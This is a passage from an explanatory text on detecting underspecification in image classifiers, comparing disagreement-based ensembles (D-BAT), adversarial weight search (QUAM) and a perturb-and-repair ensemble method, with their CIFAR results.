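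A developer could instead keep all the members and treat their disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested them on unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100. Plain ensembles made many predictions with more than 90% confidence, while most of D-BAT's were below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for plain ensembles. Because D-BAT's training rewards disagreement, the result indicates how far functions that fit the data *can* differ, whereas disagreement between seeds indicates how far they usually differ. The possible difference is more relevant for detecting underspecification, provided that the members still score well on held-out data.

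### Looking for dissent near one trained network

Some methods start from a single trained network and look for alternatives close to it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, proposed one called QUAM. For a given input x, it searches for new weights θ′ that change the prediction as much as possible while fitting the training data almost as well as the original weights θ:

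$$\max_{\theta'}\; D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta') \le L(\theta)+\gamma$$

Here D measures the difference between two predictions, L is the training loss with its usual penalty on the weights, and γ is a small allowance. The search aims to find the largest disagreement within the near-optimal set, and disagreement between seeds gives only a lower bound on it. For example, the search could find a network that classifies a cow on sand as a cow even if no seed did. But a flexible network can often change its prediction for one image without changing its other predictions, much as it memorizes an exception. A different prediction therefore shows that the training data don't force the original one, but not that the new network has learned the cow's shape.

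Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, makes random changes and then repairs them. The method alters the weights of one hidden layer, which changes that layer's output from $h(x)$ to $\tilde h(x)$. It then refits the next layer's weights W and offsets b so that, on a set of familiar calibration images, that layer computes nearly what it did before:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{x}\big\| W\tilde h(x) + b - \big(W_0\,h(x)+b_0\big)\big\|^2 + \text{a penalty on large changes}$$

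where $W_0$ and $b_0$ are the original values. Repeating this with different random changes gives an ensemble whose members agree on familiar images and may disagree elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, it separated familiar images from fairly similar unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 91.6%, and from very different ones with 95.1%. An ensemble of five separately trained networks had 91.1% and 94.6%, though it was about a point more accurate on familiar images. Building the new ensemble took at most about 100 seconds after the first network's training, which had taken over two hours.

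None of these tests involved a known shortcut, and the method may well not expose one. Quint notes that an unfamiliar input can produce little disagreement if the calibration images predict how the random changes affect it. In a network that ignores animals, a cow on sand produces nearly the same hidden activity as a camel on sand. The repair keeps the answer for the camel fixed, so it would probably keep every member's answer for the cow fixed too.
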